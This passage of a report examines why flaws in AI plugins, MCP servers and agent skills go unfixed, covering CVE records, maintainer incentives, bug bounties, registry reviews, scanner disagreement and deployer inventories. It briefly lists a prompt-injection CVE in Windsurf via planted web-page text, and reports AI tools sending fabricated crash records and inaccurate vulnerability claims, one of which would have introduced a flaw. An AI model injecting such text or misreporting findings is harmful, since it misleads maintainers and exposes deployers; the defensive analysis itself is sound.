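| DocsGPT | Altered network request | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched on the official website |
| Upsonic | Options of a permitted command | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning added in version 0.72.0 |
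| Windsurf | Planted text in a web page | CVE-2026-30615 | Reported, no fix listed |
| Agent Zero | Anyone adds a server | CVE-2026-30624 | Reported, no fix listed |
| LangFlow | Anyone adds a server | None | Acknowledged after 66 days |
| Letta | Altered network request | None | Patched on the official website |

Of the ten CVEs in OX's summary, three have the status "patched", one "warning" and six "reported". DocsGPT is among those marked "patched", but OX's advisory lists version 0.15.0, the latest at the time, as affected. It mentions a repair only on the project's own website, so people who run their own copy may still have the flaw.

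Projects with large owners can be slow to respond to flaw reports, as LangFlow was. OX reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January and kept trying to reach the maintainers until they acknowledged it on 18 March. The previous year, Meow, working alone on AI Engine, had answered a report within an hour.

### Flaws that never get a CVE

LangFlow and Letta also had no CVE in OX's advisory. Other flaws may never receive one because the maintainer does not regard them as vulnerabilities. Cursor told OX that it considers the behaviour intended because users have to accept a change to its configuration file. Several other coding assistants that OX tested also need at least one click from the user. Among the assistants, OX obtained a CVE only for Windsurf, which needed no clicks.

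Some maintainers exclude their code from vulnerability reporting. A second Model Context Protocol *Security Policy*, for the repository of reference servers, describes the servers as educational examples and does not accept vulnerability reports about them. People use such examples in practice, and flaws in them can still get CVEs by other routes. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) lists three such flaws, all critical, in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's server for the version-control system Git. Anthropic has since fixed all three.

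Perhaps more often, a user opens an issue and the maintainer fixes the code without either of them requesting a CVE identifier. This probably happened with many of the 18 flaws that Shi and colleagues found in GitHub issues rather than through the National Vulnerability Database. Those 18 make up a third of the sample, even though it came from popular projects. *Threat intelligence*, a personal website that tracks GitHub advisories, listed 297, of which 150 had a fix but no CVE. The site can't be used to estimate the overall rate, but it shows that a maintainer can publish a severity score and a fix without a CVE.

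The CVE system suits some kinds of plugin poorly. A CVE record normally lists a product and its affected versions, so deployers can check them against what they have installed. A skill copied from another person's folder may have no version number. Deployers who use a remote MCP server usually cannot tell which version is running, and prompt injection can succeed even when no version is faulty.

Automatic scanners compare a list of installed packages with a database of known vulnerabilities, so they give no warning about flaws that nobody has recorded. A deployer who relies on CVE alerts therefore cannot tell a safe plugin from one with unrecorded flaws. Flaws are likely to go unrecorded most often in little-used plugins, which researchers seldom examine and whose maintainers have the least time to file reports.

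It is also hard to limit alerts to the right plugins. He et al. searched CVE records for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" and got 119 results up to February 2026. After removing duplicates, invalid entries and unrelated uses of the abbreviation, such as chip packaging and Linux drivers, they kept 24, of which 11 concerned MCP servers. Shi et al. ran a similar search in the same month, got 116 results and judged that 35 concerned open-source MCP servers. The two teams read the records by hand and still reached very different counts, so a deployer with a keyword alert will have trouble sorting them too.

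The records may contain errors or lack details. OX's summary gives the agent application Jaaz the same CVE number as Bisheng, while its advisory gives Jaaz a different one, CVE-2026-30616. A deployer who searched for the number in the summary could find the wrong product. Scanners also rely on added details about affected packages and versions. The US standards agency NIST stopped supplying these for most new CVEs in April 2026, according to AppSec Santa (2026). Without them, scanners depend on advisories published by maintainers and GitHub, and a lone maintainer may never have written one.

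## What maintainers gain and lose by fixing flaws

Maintainers do the work of fixing a known flaw, but leaving it unfixed mostly harms deployers and their users. A flaw can therefore stay open even when the harm it causes far outweighs the work of fixing it.

### A worked example

Suppose a wrapper plugin runs on 2,000 websites and has a flaw that lets outsiders copy each site's API key. Over the next year, attackers will exploit it on one site in 200, costing each owner an average of $500. The expected loss is $5,000 (ten sites at $500 each). If half the sites install a fix, it prevents $2,500 of that loss. The fix takes the maintainer eight hours, worth $400 at $50 an hour. A maintainer who ignores the flaw can expect to lose only about $100, through bad reviews and the risk to their own site.

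The fix is worth making because it prevents more loss in total than it costs, but the maintainer would spend $400 to save themselves only $100.

A fix is generally worth making if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost, or N × p × L × u > C, where N is the number of sites, p the chance of an attack on each, L the loss per attack, u the share of sites that install the update, and C the cost of the fix. The maintainer has a selfish reason to make it only if their own benefit, B, is greater than C. A worthwhile fix goes unmade when C is between B and N × p × L × u.

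| Case | Loss the fix prevents | Cost of the fix | Maintainer's benefit | Worth making? | Selfish reason to make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 sites, half update | $2,500 | $400 | $100 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 sites, one in 20 updates | $250 | $400 | $100 | No | No |
| 100 sites, half update | $125 | $400 | $5 | No | No |
| 2,000 sites, half update, maintainer sells a paid version | $2,500 | $400 | $1,000 | Yes | Yes |

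Leaving a flaw unfixed in a plugin with 100 users is not always a failure, because an hour spent warning those users might do more good than a day spent on a repair that few of them will install.

Deployers could in principle solve the problem by paying. Twenty cents from each of the 2,000 sites would cover the fix, but every site gets the update whether or not its owner contributes.

### What maintainers earn

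The fullest public record of this problem comes from curl, a program and code library for transferring data, which has billions of installations. Curl is not a plugin and has a team of maintainers, but almost anyone can use it for free. Apple has included curl in its operating systems since 2001 but has never sponsored the project or bought support, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), the blog of curl's founder and lead developer.

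In July 2026 curl's maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports but promised to keep serving customers with support contracts. Companies worried about the gap could have bought a contract, but none did. Stenberg concludes that commercial users were not worried. They may also have expected the team to fix anything serious for free, as it always had.

The maintainers do have reasons to fix flaws. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that no law requires an open-source project to repair its code, but that curl would damage its reputation if it stopped. Several curl developers also sell support under contracts that require secure releases. He adds that ignoring real vulnerabilities would betray users. The worked example leaves out this motive.

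Jordy Meow, who sells a paid version of AI Engine, also has customers to lose. Most agent plugin authors probably have much less at stake, although Li and colleagues did not measure whether ClawHub's authors earn money from their skills. Maintainers can also sell the plugin itself, but the buyer may be hostile, as happened with Essential Plugins.

Security work can also keep volunteer maintainers from the work they enjoy. During the July break, curl's developers went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation, which reminded Stenberg why they write open-source software.

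### Cheap to publish, still costly to maintain

AI coding tools have made plugins much easier to write. Patchstack describes web agencies that generate new WordPress plugins on demand, and TrendAI found signs of AI-written code in at least a fifth of MCP repositories. Weekly submissions to the WordPress directory roughly tripled between 2025 and May 2026, and AI tools are a likely cause.

After publication, somebody still has to read reports, keep up with changes in the host and in dependencies, and test each release. AI tools help with some of this. In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg credits them with writing patches and test cases and with building reproducers, small programs that trigger a flaw. But the curl team needs hours to days to assess each report and can usually fix a confirmed flaw quickly, so a tool that writes the fix saves little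 of the total time.

Someone who had a model write their plugin may also struggle to judge a report about it. Stenberg suspects a similar problem at curl, where some people who send AI-assisted code changes do not seem to understand what their agent produced. The number of such changes rose steeply in the autumn of 2026. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, he says the project responded by limiting each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

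### Reports written with AI

Worthless reports were the first problem. The slides describe one about a function that does not exist, with a made-up record of a crash. A maintainer had to establish that each such claim was false, often many times a day.

According to Stenberg, inaccurate reports have practically disappeared at curl since spring 2026, and a much larger number of accurate ones have replaced them. Willison (2026) quotes a May post in which Stenberg said curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate. In October the project received about ten a day for several days in a row. Not every project has seen the same improvement, and Google was still complaining in October that most automated reports were invalid.

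A report can correctly identify a bug and still be wrong to call it a vulnerability. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, which looks for flaws in open-source projects that sign up, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The last was so wrong that an inexperienced maintainer who trusted it and made the proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

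Some suggested patches were almost exactly right, but most repairs needed a person to work through a very long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs were still open. Many of the problems were theoretical, and no user had ever encountered them.

In the worked example, if one report in nine describes a real vulnerability, as in the curl scan, and each report takes two hours to assess, then finding the real one takes 18 hours, or $900 of the maintainer's time. The $400 fix brings the total to $1,300, which is still less than the $2,500 loss that the fix prevents. Deployers would therefore want the maintainer to read the reports, but the maintainer's own benefit is still $100.

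The sender's costs have fallen at the same time. Stenberg's slides quote the security company Contrast Security on a $315 scan that produced 3,560 findings in a large business application. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take $128,000 of engineers' time. The 30 minutes is an assumption, but even at two minutes each, the review would cost many times more than the scan.

Maintainers can't simply dismiss minor reports either. If curl refuses a CVE for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another organisation will assign one, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026). Since 26 October 2026 the project has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. Because the maintainers are overloaded, deployers lose some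 of the protection of coordinated disclosure.

### Bounty programmes that closed or narrowed

A bug bounty pays people who report flaws. curl started one in 2019 with HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that it would stop on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the reward gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems. Ending the bounty may have discouraged invented reports, but by May curl was receiving reports at twice the 2025 rate.

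Other bug bounty programmes also changed in 2026. HackerOne stopped taking submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for flaws in open-source software since 2012, while it looked for a better approach, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). NodeBB, a forum program whose bounty of $64 to $512 also covered some of its plugins, revised its rules in April. In *Updates to NodeBB's Bug Bounty Program*, julian (2026) complains of reporters who cannot defend their own claims.

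On 1 October, Google suspended its bounty for flaws in its own open-source projects. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that the company said the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. Google still accepts supply chain reports and plans to give an update on the programme in early 2027. According to Bluehost's *WordPress Core Security Initiative Narrows Bug Bounty*, WordPress narrowed the bounty for its core software to flaws that an outsider could exploit.

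The change most relevant to small plugins came at Patchstack, which receives reports about WordPress plugins of all kinds. In *The Future of The Patchstack Bug Bounty Program* (Jong, 2026), its security research lead writes that more than 20 researchers sometimes reported the same flaw. Others submitted claims that they had never tested on the plugin. Since June 2026, Patchstack has rejected most reports of flaws that require the contributor role to exploit, which an administrator has to grant. It also bans people for a week if their reports contain uncorrected AI errors. The duplicates are a warning too, because attackers can use the same tools to find the same flaws.

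Wordfence's programme for WordPress plugins remained open. Wordfence (2025) counted 325 submissions in July 2025, and Wordfence (2026) counted 1,718 in March 2026 but does not attribute the increase to AI. Of the 1,288 that arrived in April, Wordfence (2026) rejected 572, set aside 371 as duplicates and ruled 165 out of scope, leaving 180 (14%) that qualified. Wordfence checks reports before passing them to developers, which spares the maintainer of a wrapper plugin much of this work. An MCP server developer who hears directly from a researcher, as Padilla's contacts did, has no such filter.

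### Money for finding and money for fixing

Emiliano Versini earned $2,145 for reporting the AI Engine flaw that exposed access tokens, according to Wordfence. The bounty programme pays researchers, not developers, so none of the money covered Meow's time on the fix.

Wordfence advertises bounties of up to $31,200, but in April 2026 its highest reward was $4,914 and the average was $205.86. Rewards depend heavily on how many sites run the plugin.

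| Active installations | Qualifying reports, April 2026 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–499 | 2 | $33.00 |
| 500–999 | 3 | $10.67 |
| 1,000–49,999 | 65 | $170.98 |
| 50,000–99,999 | 30 | $93.93 |
| 100,000–999,999 | 46 | $349.17 |
| 1,000,000–4,999,999 | 4 | $456.50 |
| 5,000,000 or more | 6 | $1,416.40 |
| Plugins outside the WordPress.org directory | 22 | $207.28 |

Only five of the 180 qualifying reports concerned plugins with fewer than 1,000 installations, and those five earned about $20 each on average. Wordfence also requires a plugin to have at least 25 installations for flaws that could give an attacker control of the whole site, and at least 500 for the most common types of serious flaw. These rules sensibly direct researchers to the plugins where a flaw could do the most harm, but leave them little reason to examine the smallest ones.

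Much less money goes to fixing flaws than to finding them. The Internet Bug Bounty had paid out more than $1.5 million by the time it paused, with 80% going to finders and 20% to fixes, according to CSO Online. That comes to a little over $20,000 a year for fixes, spread over the projects it covered. Wordfence paid $37,054 for finding flaws in April 2026 alone.

Google pays for security improvements through its Patch Rewards Program. The *Patch Rewards Program Rules* limit it to a list of chosen projects and those in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software, so few small AI plugins are likely to qualify. Google also used to pay developers in advance so they could prioritize security work, but it says it closed that scheme to new nominations in December 2024.

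A bounty can also make the finder do more of the repair. Google's 2026 rules for Android strongly favour reports that include a proposed patch, according to SecurityWeek. This helps only if the patch is good, and a maintainer still has to check it. The curl team had to write most of its own fixes even though many of the scanner's reports included a patch.

### Whether lack of time explains unfixed flaws

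At curl, time is plainly short. Stenberg describes every key maintainer as overloaded, and reports had crowded out other work until the July break.

This explanation fits ClawHub's authors less well. When Li and colleagues scanned the skills again, 55% of those with a vulnerable dependency had a new release, compared with 43% of all skills. Yet their authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of cases, although the fix may often have meant changing one version number.

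Many authors may not have known about the problem. Li and colleagues note that people publish skills without the automatic tools that, in older registries, flag or replace outdated packages. Some authors copied in a list of every package on their computer and may never have looked at the individual entries.

Ignoring the flaws may also have been reasonable, since an agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills. For the rest, the chance of an attack through the skill is close to zero, so even a five-minute fix would prevent almost no loss. But few maintainers would check this as the researchers did. Most probably ignored the flaws without knowing they were harmless, and the same habit would leave the few dangerous ones unfixed.

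The repeat scan covered only dependencies, so it can't show whether authors fixed the far more exploitable flaws in their own code. Evidence from MCP servers suggests that time is not the only obstacle to fixing those flaws either. In Shi and colleagues' sample, more maintainers replied to a report but left the flaw in place than didn't reply.

### Whether payment solves the problem

Unpaid work may not be the main cause of unfixed flaws, because paid plugins do not appear to be safer. In 2025, Patchstack found three times as many known exploited vulnerabilities in premium WordPress plugins and themes as in free ones. Its programme for the most urgent flaws also found 33 highly critical ones in premium products and 12 in free ones.

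These numbers can't show that paid plugins are less secure, because Patchstack deliberately searched premium marketplaces that year and was bound to find more flaws there. It received 1,983 valid reports of flaws in products that were premium or had a paid tier, and judged 76% of those flaws exploitable in real attacks. But it doesn't say how many premium products were examined, so their flaw rate can't be compared with that of free products. Counts of exploited flaws also depend on where companies search, because a company has to know about a flaw before it can recognise attacks on it.

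The figures show that charging for a plugin doesn't ensure that its code is secure. Buyers cannot easily inspect the code, so a careless developer may lose few sales until an attack occurs. In the worked example, payment changes the maintainer's decision only if leaving the flaw open would reduce their income.

What customers pay for may therefore matter more than whether a plugin is free. Someone who buys a plugin once has already paid by the time a flaw appears, while curl's support customers pay for secure releases and can leave if they don't get them. Patchstack's comparison combines one-off purchases with subscriptions, so it doesn't test whether contracts like curl's lead to faster fixes.

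## How much the review teams can check

Many deployers find plugins through a registry, so its staff could in principle catch flaws that a maintainer has no time or reason to look for. They can check a new plugin before listing it, check each update before distributing it, or act when someone reports a problem with a listed one.

Checking submissions takes one review per plugin, but it misses all later changes, including any attack that starts with the plugin being sold or taken over. Checking updates can catch those attacks, but there are far more updates than new plugins. Acting on reports takes the least work. However, someone has to find the problem first, and removing a listing does not remove copies already installed.

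### Three registries compared

| Registry | New plugin | Update | After a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress.org | Automated scan and human review before listing | Six-hour wait and automated scan, with high-risk releases blocked | Staff can close the plugin to new downloads |
| ClawHub | Automated scans and an automated verdict | Same scans for each release | Staff can hide a listing or ban an account |
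| Official MCP registry | Check that the publisher controls the name | New entry with a new version number, no code scan | Staff can remove illegal content, malware, spam and broken servers |

ClawHub, part of the OpenClaw project, lets anyone publish and relies on automated scans to sort the submissions. Scan results include "clean" and "suspicious", and publishers can contest a wrong one. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* warns users that a good result does not guarantee that a release is safe. Signed-in users can report malicious listings, misleading descriptions and undeclared permissions, according to ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety*. But OpenClaw's *Security* tells anyone who finds a vulnerability in a skill's own code to contact its publisher, so they still depend on the maintainer.

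The official MCP registry checks much less. It stores a description of each server and a pointer to its package or web address, not the code, and it leaves code scanning to others. Publishers have to prove that they control the name they use, for example through a GitHub account or a domain. This makes it harder to pose as a known company but doesn't show whether the server is safe.

MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive". The policy covers removing illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, so it gives no clear ground for removing a working server with a serious vulnerability. To report a malicious server, users have to contact the package registry that hosts the code and open an issue on GitHub.

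### How WordPress.org keeps up with submissions

WordPress.org publishes far more about its reviewing than the other two registries do. Its figures do not separate wrapper plugins from other plugins, so they show how much work the reviewers can handle but not how well they check AI plugins.

The Plugins Team received about 150 submissions a week in 2024 and about 330 by the end of 2025, according to *A Year in the Plugins Team*. The team was no larger at the end of 2025 than at the start. That year it reviewed 12,713 plugins in more than 58,000 reviews, because most plugins need several. A reviewer sends the author a list of problems, the author uploads a corrected version, and a reviewer checks it again. Approved plugins averaged 6.19 rounds each in the first eight months of 2025, according to David Perez, a team member.

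In those eight months, an automated system that uses AI started 85.3% of first reviews, and people then confirmed or dismissed what it found. The team's scanner also checks a plugin's ownership, its use of brand names and whether its name conflicts with an existing plugin's. The reviewers found 59,137 problems in 2025, but the team does not say how many concerned security. A plugin may therefore have needed six rounds of review only because of problems with its name.

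Authors also cause delays. In 2025, reviewers got no reply from authors about 38.7% of the plugins they reviewed, so the time spent on those first reviews added nothing to the directory.

In early 2026, the team received submissions faster than it could review them. The queue for a first review grew from 301 plugins at the start of February to 580 by the end of the month, and peaked at about 1,050 in mid-April. Three new reviewers started training in early April, and by June the queue was nearly empty. The team completed nearly 3,000 first reviews in May, compared with about 1,100 in May 2025, according to *Update on the status of the team*.

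The new reviewers clearly helped, but the team also credits AI-assisted checks and its existing members. The team received about 700 submissions a week in May, or roughly 3,100 a month, so even in that record month it reviewed new plugins only about as fast as they arrived.

#### Why the queue still holds more than 4,000 plugins

The team's weekly statistics show 4,891 plugins in the queue on 20 April and 4,743 on 14 June, after the backlog had supposedly gone. These totals seem to contradict this account, but they also include plugins that have had a first reply, most of which are waiting for their authors to respond.

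The April and May rows below come from two weekly posts titled *Plugins Team* (2026). The later reports are in *Documentation Team Update* (2026) and *Test Team Update* (2026), two pages of posts from WordPress.org teams.

| Report (2026) | Requested | Approved | Rejected | Waiting for first review | Waiting for author | Waiting for team after first reply | Whole queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
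| 20 April | 522 | 257 | 282 | 827 | 3,673 | 391 | 4,891 |
| 4 May | 546 | 385 | 209 | 478 | 3,750 | 542 | 4,770 |
| 8 June | 673 | 376 | 162 | 207 | 3,763 | 832 | 4,802 |
| 14 June | 759 | 572 | 302 | 69 | 3,937 | 737 | 4,743 |
| 31 August | 815 | 770 | 318 | 167 | 3,958 | 590 | 4,715 |
| 7 September | 878 | 651 | 183 | 160 | 4,050 | 683 | 4,893 |

Clearing the first-review queue moved some of the work to a later stage. Between 20 April and 8 June, the number of plugins waiting for a first review fell by 620, while the number waiting for the team after a first reply rose by 441. The two queues together fell from 1,218 plugins on 20 April to 843 on 7 September, an improvement of about a third, but proportionally much smaller than the fall in the first-review queue alone.

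In the week reported on 20 April, the team received 522 plugins and decided on 539. Over all six weeks in the table, decisions exceeded requests by 274, but 273 of those came from the week reported on 31 August. If a few reviewers fell ill or submissions jumped again, the queue could easily start growing again.

Submissions sometimes fall. *Should You Submit a Plugin to WordPress.org in 2026?* (Dubey, 2026) cites 507 submissions for a week in late September, when 3,860 of the 4,598 plugins in the queue were waiting for their authors.

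The team's approval rate also rose over these months, from 48% of the plugins it decided on in the week reported on 20 April to 78% in the week reported on 7 September. Plugin authors may be preparing better submissions, which is how the team explains a similar rise in 2025, or busy reviewers may be checking less strictly. Nobody has published an independent test of the approved plugins that could settle this.

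The statistics also include closures of published plugins, which ranged from 29 to 158 a week in the six reports. They don't include the reasons, so they don't show how many closures followed a security report.

### Checking every update

Until June 2026, the team examined a plugin thoroughly before listing it but let later releases through without such a review. There were too many for people to read. *Protect The Shire*, which announced the change that June, reports more than 3,000 commits to the plugin repository in one day. Many commits (saved changes) are trivial, but there are still hundreds of releases a day. Reading 300 of them at ten minutes each would take 50 hours of work a day.

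The team's Plugin Check tool had already been scanning each new version since October 2025, but the results went into an internal report and did not block releases. From August 2025, developers could choose to delay their own releases by 24 hours, according to webhosting.today (2026). On 5 June 2026 the delay became the default for every plugin, and WordPress's co-founder Matt Mullenweg introduced an AI reviewer called Gandalf to check releases during that time.

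Several AI models and a malware scanner called Jetpack Scan now analyse the changes in each release while it waits. *Automated Security Review*, the guide for developers, says the system combines their findings and gives each finding a risk score. If the highest score reaches a threshold, WordPress.org withholds the release and emails the developers the file and line behind each finding. Sites keep the previous version, and the developers can publish a corrected one, which goes through the same check. The score measures risk, not intent, so both malware and careless mistakes can block a release.

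#### What has happened since June

The best evidence that the wait works is an attack on Advanced Responsive Video Embedder, an ordinary WordPress plugin with about 20,000 active installations. On 28 July someone added a back door to a new release. Perez (2026) writes in *Automated security review for plugin releases* that the automated review gave the release a high risk score and that WordPress.org never distributed it through its update system.

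At that time, however, a high score did not block a release, so a person still had to act. The team closed the plugin to downloads 26 minutes after Wordfence alerted it. Since 9 September the system has blocked high-risk releases automatically.

The wait probably made a modest difference in this case. *Protect The Shire solves one problem, but risks making another worse* (Rafaela, 2026) reports that Wordfence found the back door about two hours after the code appeared. If Wordfence raised the alarm at once, the release would have been available for about two and a half hours without the wait. Sites check for updates twice a day by default, so roughly a fifth of those with automatic updates would have installed it, or at most about 4,000 sites. Without the wait, an attack that took a day to find would have reached nearly all sites with automatic updates.

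The same wait holds up security fixes. Rafaela, who works for Patchstack, measured a typical delay of about 24.4 hours until 15 July and about 6.8 hours from 16 July. The delay applied to both automatic updates and the dashboard's update button, and fixes for published vulnerabilities waited as long as any other release. Over 17 days, it held up 81 such fixes for 79 plugins, which together had about 9.9 million installations. Nine of the fixes were for flaws rated 9.0 or higher out of 10.

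Fewer than 9.9 million sites were exposed, because some of those installations were not running the vulnerable version and others had a different defence. Patchstack has a commercial reason to stress the delay, but it looked for attacks during the waits it measured and reports finding none. So far, the delay has stopped one known attack and has not led to any known break-in, but a few months of evidence is weak support for either finding.

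WordPress.org could let fixes for published vulnerabilities skip the queue, as Rafaela suggests. But a hostile owner could label a malicious release as an urgent fix, so the label would still need checking. Mullenweg expects the wait to shrink to minutes as the automated review improves, which would remove most of the conflict between reviewing releases and shipping fixes quickly.

The review has gaps that a shorter wait would not fix. It analyses the changes in each release, so it may miss an old flaw in unchanged code. If a release fixes one vulnerability but contains another that scores above the threshold, sites stay on the old version, exposed to the first vulnerability, until the developer publishes another release.

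It is also unclear how well the models recognise the mistakes that matter most in AI plugins, such as a missing permission check on a function that an agent can call. All 18 recent flaws that Wordfence listed in AI Engine became public while the reviews were running. Some may date from earlier releases, and the reviewers may have scored others too low to block a release. Perez's announcement gives no totals for blocked releases or false alarms, so the system's accuracy is unknown.

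When the review raises a false alarm, the maintainer does much of the work of resolving it. Developers can appeal by replying to the email, but the team warns that publishing a changed release is almost always quicker than waiting for a person to consider the appeal. A lone maintainer may therefore rewrite correct code to pass the scan.

### Why ClawHub's scanners disagree

ClawHub depends on automated scans even more than WordPress.org does. *ClawHub Security Signals* compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills, using the latest version of each as of 31 May 2026.

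VirusTotal passes a skill's files to about 70 antivirus engines and checks web addresses against lists of known bad ones. Static analysis searches the files for risky patterns, such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses fixed rules and a language model to judge what the skill's instructions tell an agent to do and what powers they require. ClawScan then uses all three results to rate the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious.

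The three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but all three agreed on only 468. One scanner alone accounted for 81.9% of the flagged skills. For any two scanners, the skills both flagged made up at most 10.4% of those flagged by at least one of them. The study also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the three pairs scored between 0.045 and 0.082.

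The 10.4% overlap between SkillSpector and static analysis makes their disagreement look greater than it is, because SkillSpector flags almost half of all skills and static analysis flags fewer than 7%. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did, the overlap could not have exceeded 13.5%. SkillSpector actually flagged 79% of those skills. VirusTotal and static analysis flag similar numbers of skills, so their disagreement is more informative. They flagged 586 of the same skills, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

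Much of the disagreement comes from the tools looking for different things. A skill called granola copies meeting notes to the user's computer, using the access token from an application where the user is already logged in. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but ClawScan judged it clean because the skill does this openly and for its stated purpose. ClawScan called a skill for controlling Roku television devices suspicious, even though it came from a trusted OpenClaw maintainer, because its description did not make clear that it could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram.

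ClawScan judged 206 skills to be malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them and SkillSpector only 14, and no scanner had flagged 50. ClawScan received VirusTotal's results before reaching its verdicts, so their agreement is not independent evidence that VirusTotal detects malware best. A language model made nearly all the verdicts, and the study does not treat them as ground truth. Its authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which supply the systems it describes, but they released the data for others to check.

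#### What false alarms cost

The time needed to check false alarms is the number of harmless plugins times the share a scanner wrongly flags times the time each check takes. If a scanner wrongly flags 5% of 67,000 harmless skills and each alarm takes ten minutes to check, reviewers would need about 560 hours to check 3,350 false alarms. At 1%, they would still need about 110 hours.

Real figures from ClawHub allow a more detailed estimate. The table counts every flagged skill with a clean verdict as a false alarm and again assumes ten minutes for each.

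| Scanner | Skills flagged | Of these, judged clean | Hours to check the clean ones | Of these, judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 1,847 | 308 | 150 |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 1,355 | 226 | 26 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 13,633 | 2,272 | 14 |

Checking SkillSpector's clean results would take one full-time reviewer more than a year. ClawHub grew by about 930 listings a week between late June and mid-July 2026. If new skills resemble the old ones, SkillSpector would flag about 190 harmless ones a week, adding another 31 hours of checking, not counting updates to existing skills.

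It is harsh to call some of these results false alarms. SkillSpector is meant to warn users about skills with broad powers, and its warning about granola was accurate, so it is a false alarm only to a reviewer looking for malware. Ten minutes may also be too short, since establishing whether an attacker could reach a flaw can take far longer. When Li and colleagues read flagged ClawHub skills by hand, they confirmed flaws in little more than a third.

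ClawHub avoids most of this work by showing users a warning, which in effect leaves the review to whoever wants to install a skill. ClawScan judged 37.8% of the skills suspicious, a label the study describes as a signal to review a skill before trusting it. Reviewing all 25,504 would take about 4,250 hours. A warning on more than a third of listings probably does little to help users choose between them, and users who see it often may learn to ignore it.

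### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

Deployers also rely on NIST analysts, a review team outside the registries, to add severity scores and product names to the CVE records in the National Vulnerability Database. NIST sharply reduced this work in early 2024, and a large backlog of unanalysed records had built up by April 2026, when it stopped adding details to most new CVEs.

CVE-2025-11749, the AI Engine flaw that exposed access tokens, is marked "deferred", which means NIST does not currently plan to analyse it. Wordfence rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10, so a deferred vulnerability can still be severe.

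The delay matters less in this case because Wordfence had already published a score and the affected versions. A security company is less likely to have done the same for a vulnerability in a little-known MCP server.

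## What a deployer can do and how well it works

Registries and vulnerability databases miss many flaws, so deployers have to provide some of their own protection. Most of the controls they can use are free but take time that a small organisation may not have. Researchers have measured the effect of only a few of these controls.

### Keeping an inventory

An inventory is a list of every plugin an organisation runs, with its version, its source and the credentials it holds. When someone publishes a flaw, the deployer can check the list and know within minutes whether it affects them. WordPress shows a site's plugins on one screen. Agent plugins are harder to track, because one machine may have several hosts, each with its own configuration file.

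mcpguards' *mcp-lock*, a free tool, searches a machine for these files. For each MCP server it records the exact version and a hash, a short code calculated from the package's contents. A later run gives a warning if anything has changed. The tool works for servers published on npm but cannot lock those on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.

Larger organisations can control the list centrally. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes a gateway that sits between agents and MCP servers and blocks any server outside an approved catalogue, so the catalogue also serves as the inventory. Enterprise administrators can send chosen plugins to everyone in their company who uses Copilot's command-line agent (GitHub, 2026), and users cannot override these choices on their own machines (GitHub, *CLI plugin reference*). In November 2026 GitHub gave administrators a setting that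 requires skills and MCP servers to come only through plugins (KBY Technologies, *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*). A five-person firm without an enterprise account can keep a spreadsheet instead, but everyone has to remember to update it.

#### Skills that depend on other skills

A complete list of installed skills can leave out most of the software they bring in. *Skills Are Not Islands* found that 36.60% of 1.43 million skills depend on another skill, a software package or an outside service such as an MCP server. Only 1.40% have a field for declaring dependencies. The other skills with dependencies mention them in their instructions or scripts.

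Standard inventory tools look for the files in which programs normally declare their packages, so they do badly on skills. Researchers tested five of them on 500 hand-labelled skills. ScanCode found the most packages, 66% of them, but 61% of the packages it listed were wrong. None of the five can recognise a dependency on another skill or on a service. The researchers' own tool found 98% of all dependencies, though they also designed the test.

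A skill that reuses other skills also brings in their packages, and those of any skills they reuse in turn, without listing them itself. The most extreme case in the study is a skill called windows-95-web-designer, which declares no packages and names only three other skills, but those skills and their own dependencies bring in 1,754 packages. The median skill has only half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones, but 22.42% of the skills with dependencies get packages only through skills they reuse.

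This matters when attackers compromise a popular package, as they did with axios. The study found 3,413 skills that depend on axios, but only 68 of them name it directly. A deployer who searched the text of their skills for "axios" would probably find nothing, even if an agent were about to install it.

### Removing unused plugins

Once a deployer deletes a plugin, attackers can't exploit it and its maintainer can't send it a malicious update. Deletion is probably the easiest control, although nobody appears to have measured how many attacks it prevents. It works better than deactivation, because a deactivated WordPress plugin leaves its files on the server.

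Turning off unused features has a similar effect. The two AI Engine flaws from 2025 affected only sites with optional MCP settings switched on, so a site whose owner had tried the feature and turned it off again was safe from both.

The deployer also has to cancel the plugin's credentials with whoever issued them, because a copied key keeps working after the plugin is removed. Skills can be hard to remove because they often refer to each other. *Skills Are Not Islands* describes a collection of 140 Bitcoin skills that all refer to one another, so deleting one could break the others.

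### Limiting permissions and credentials

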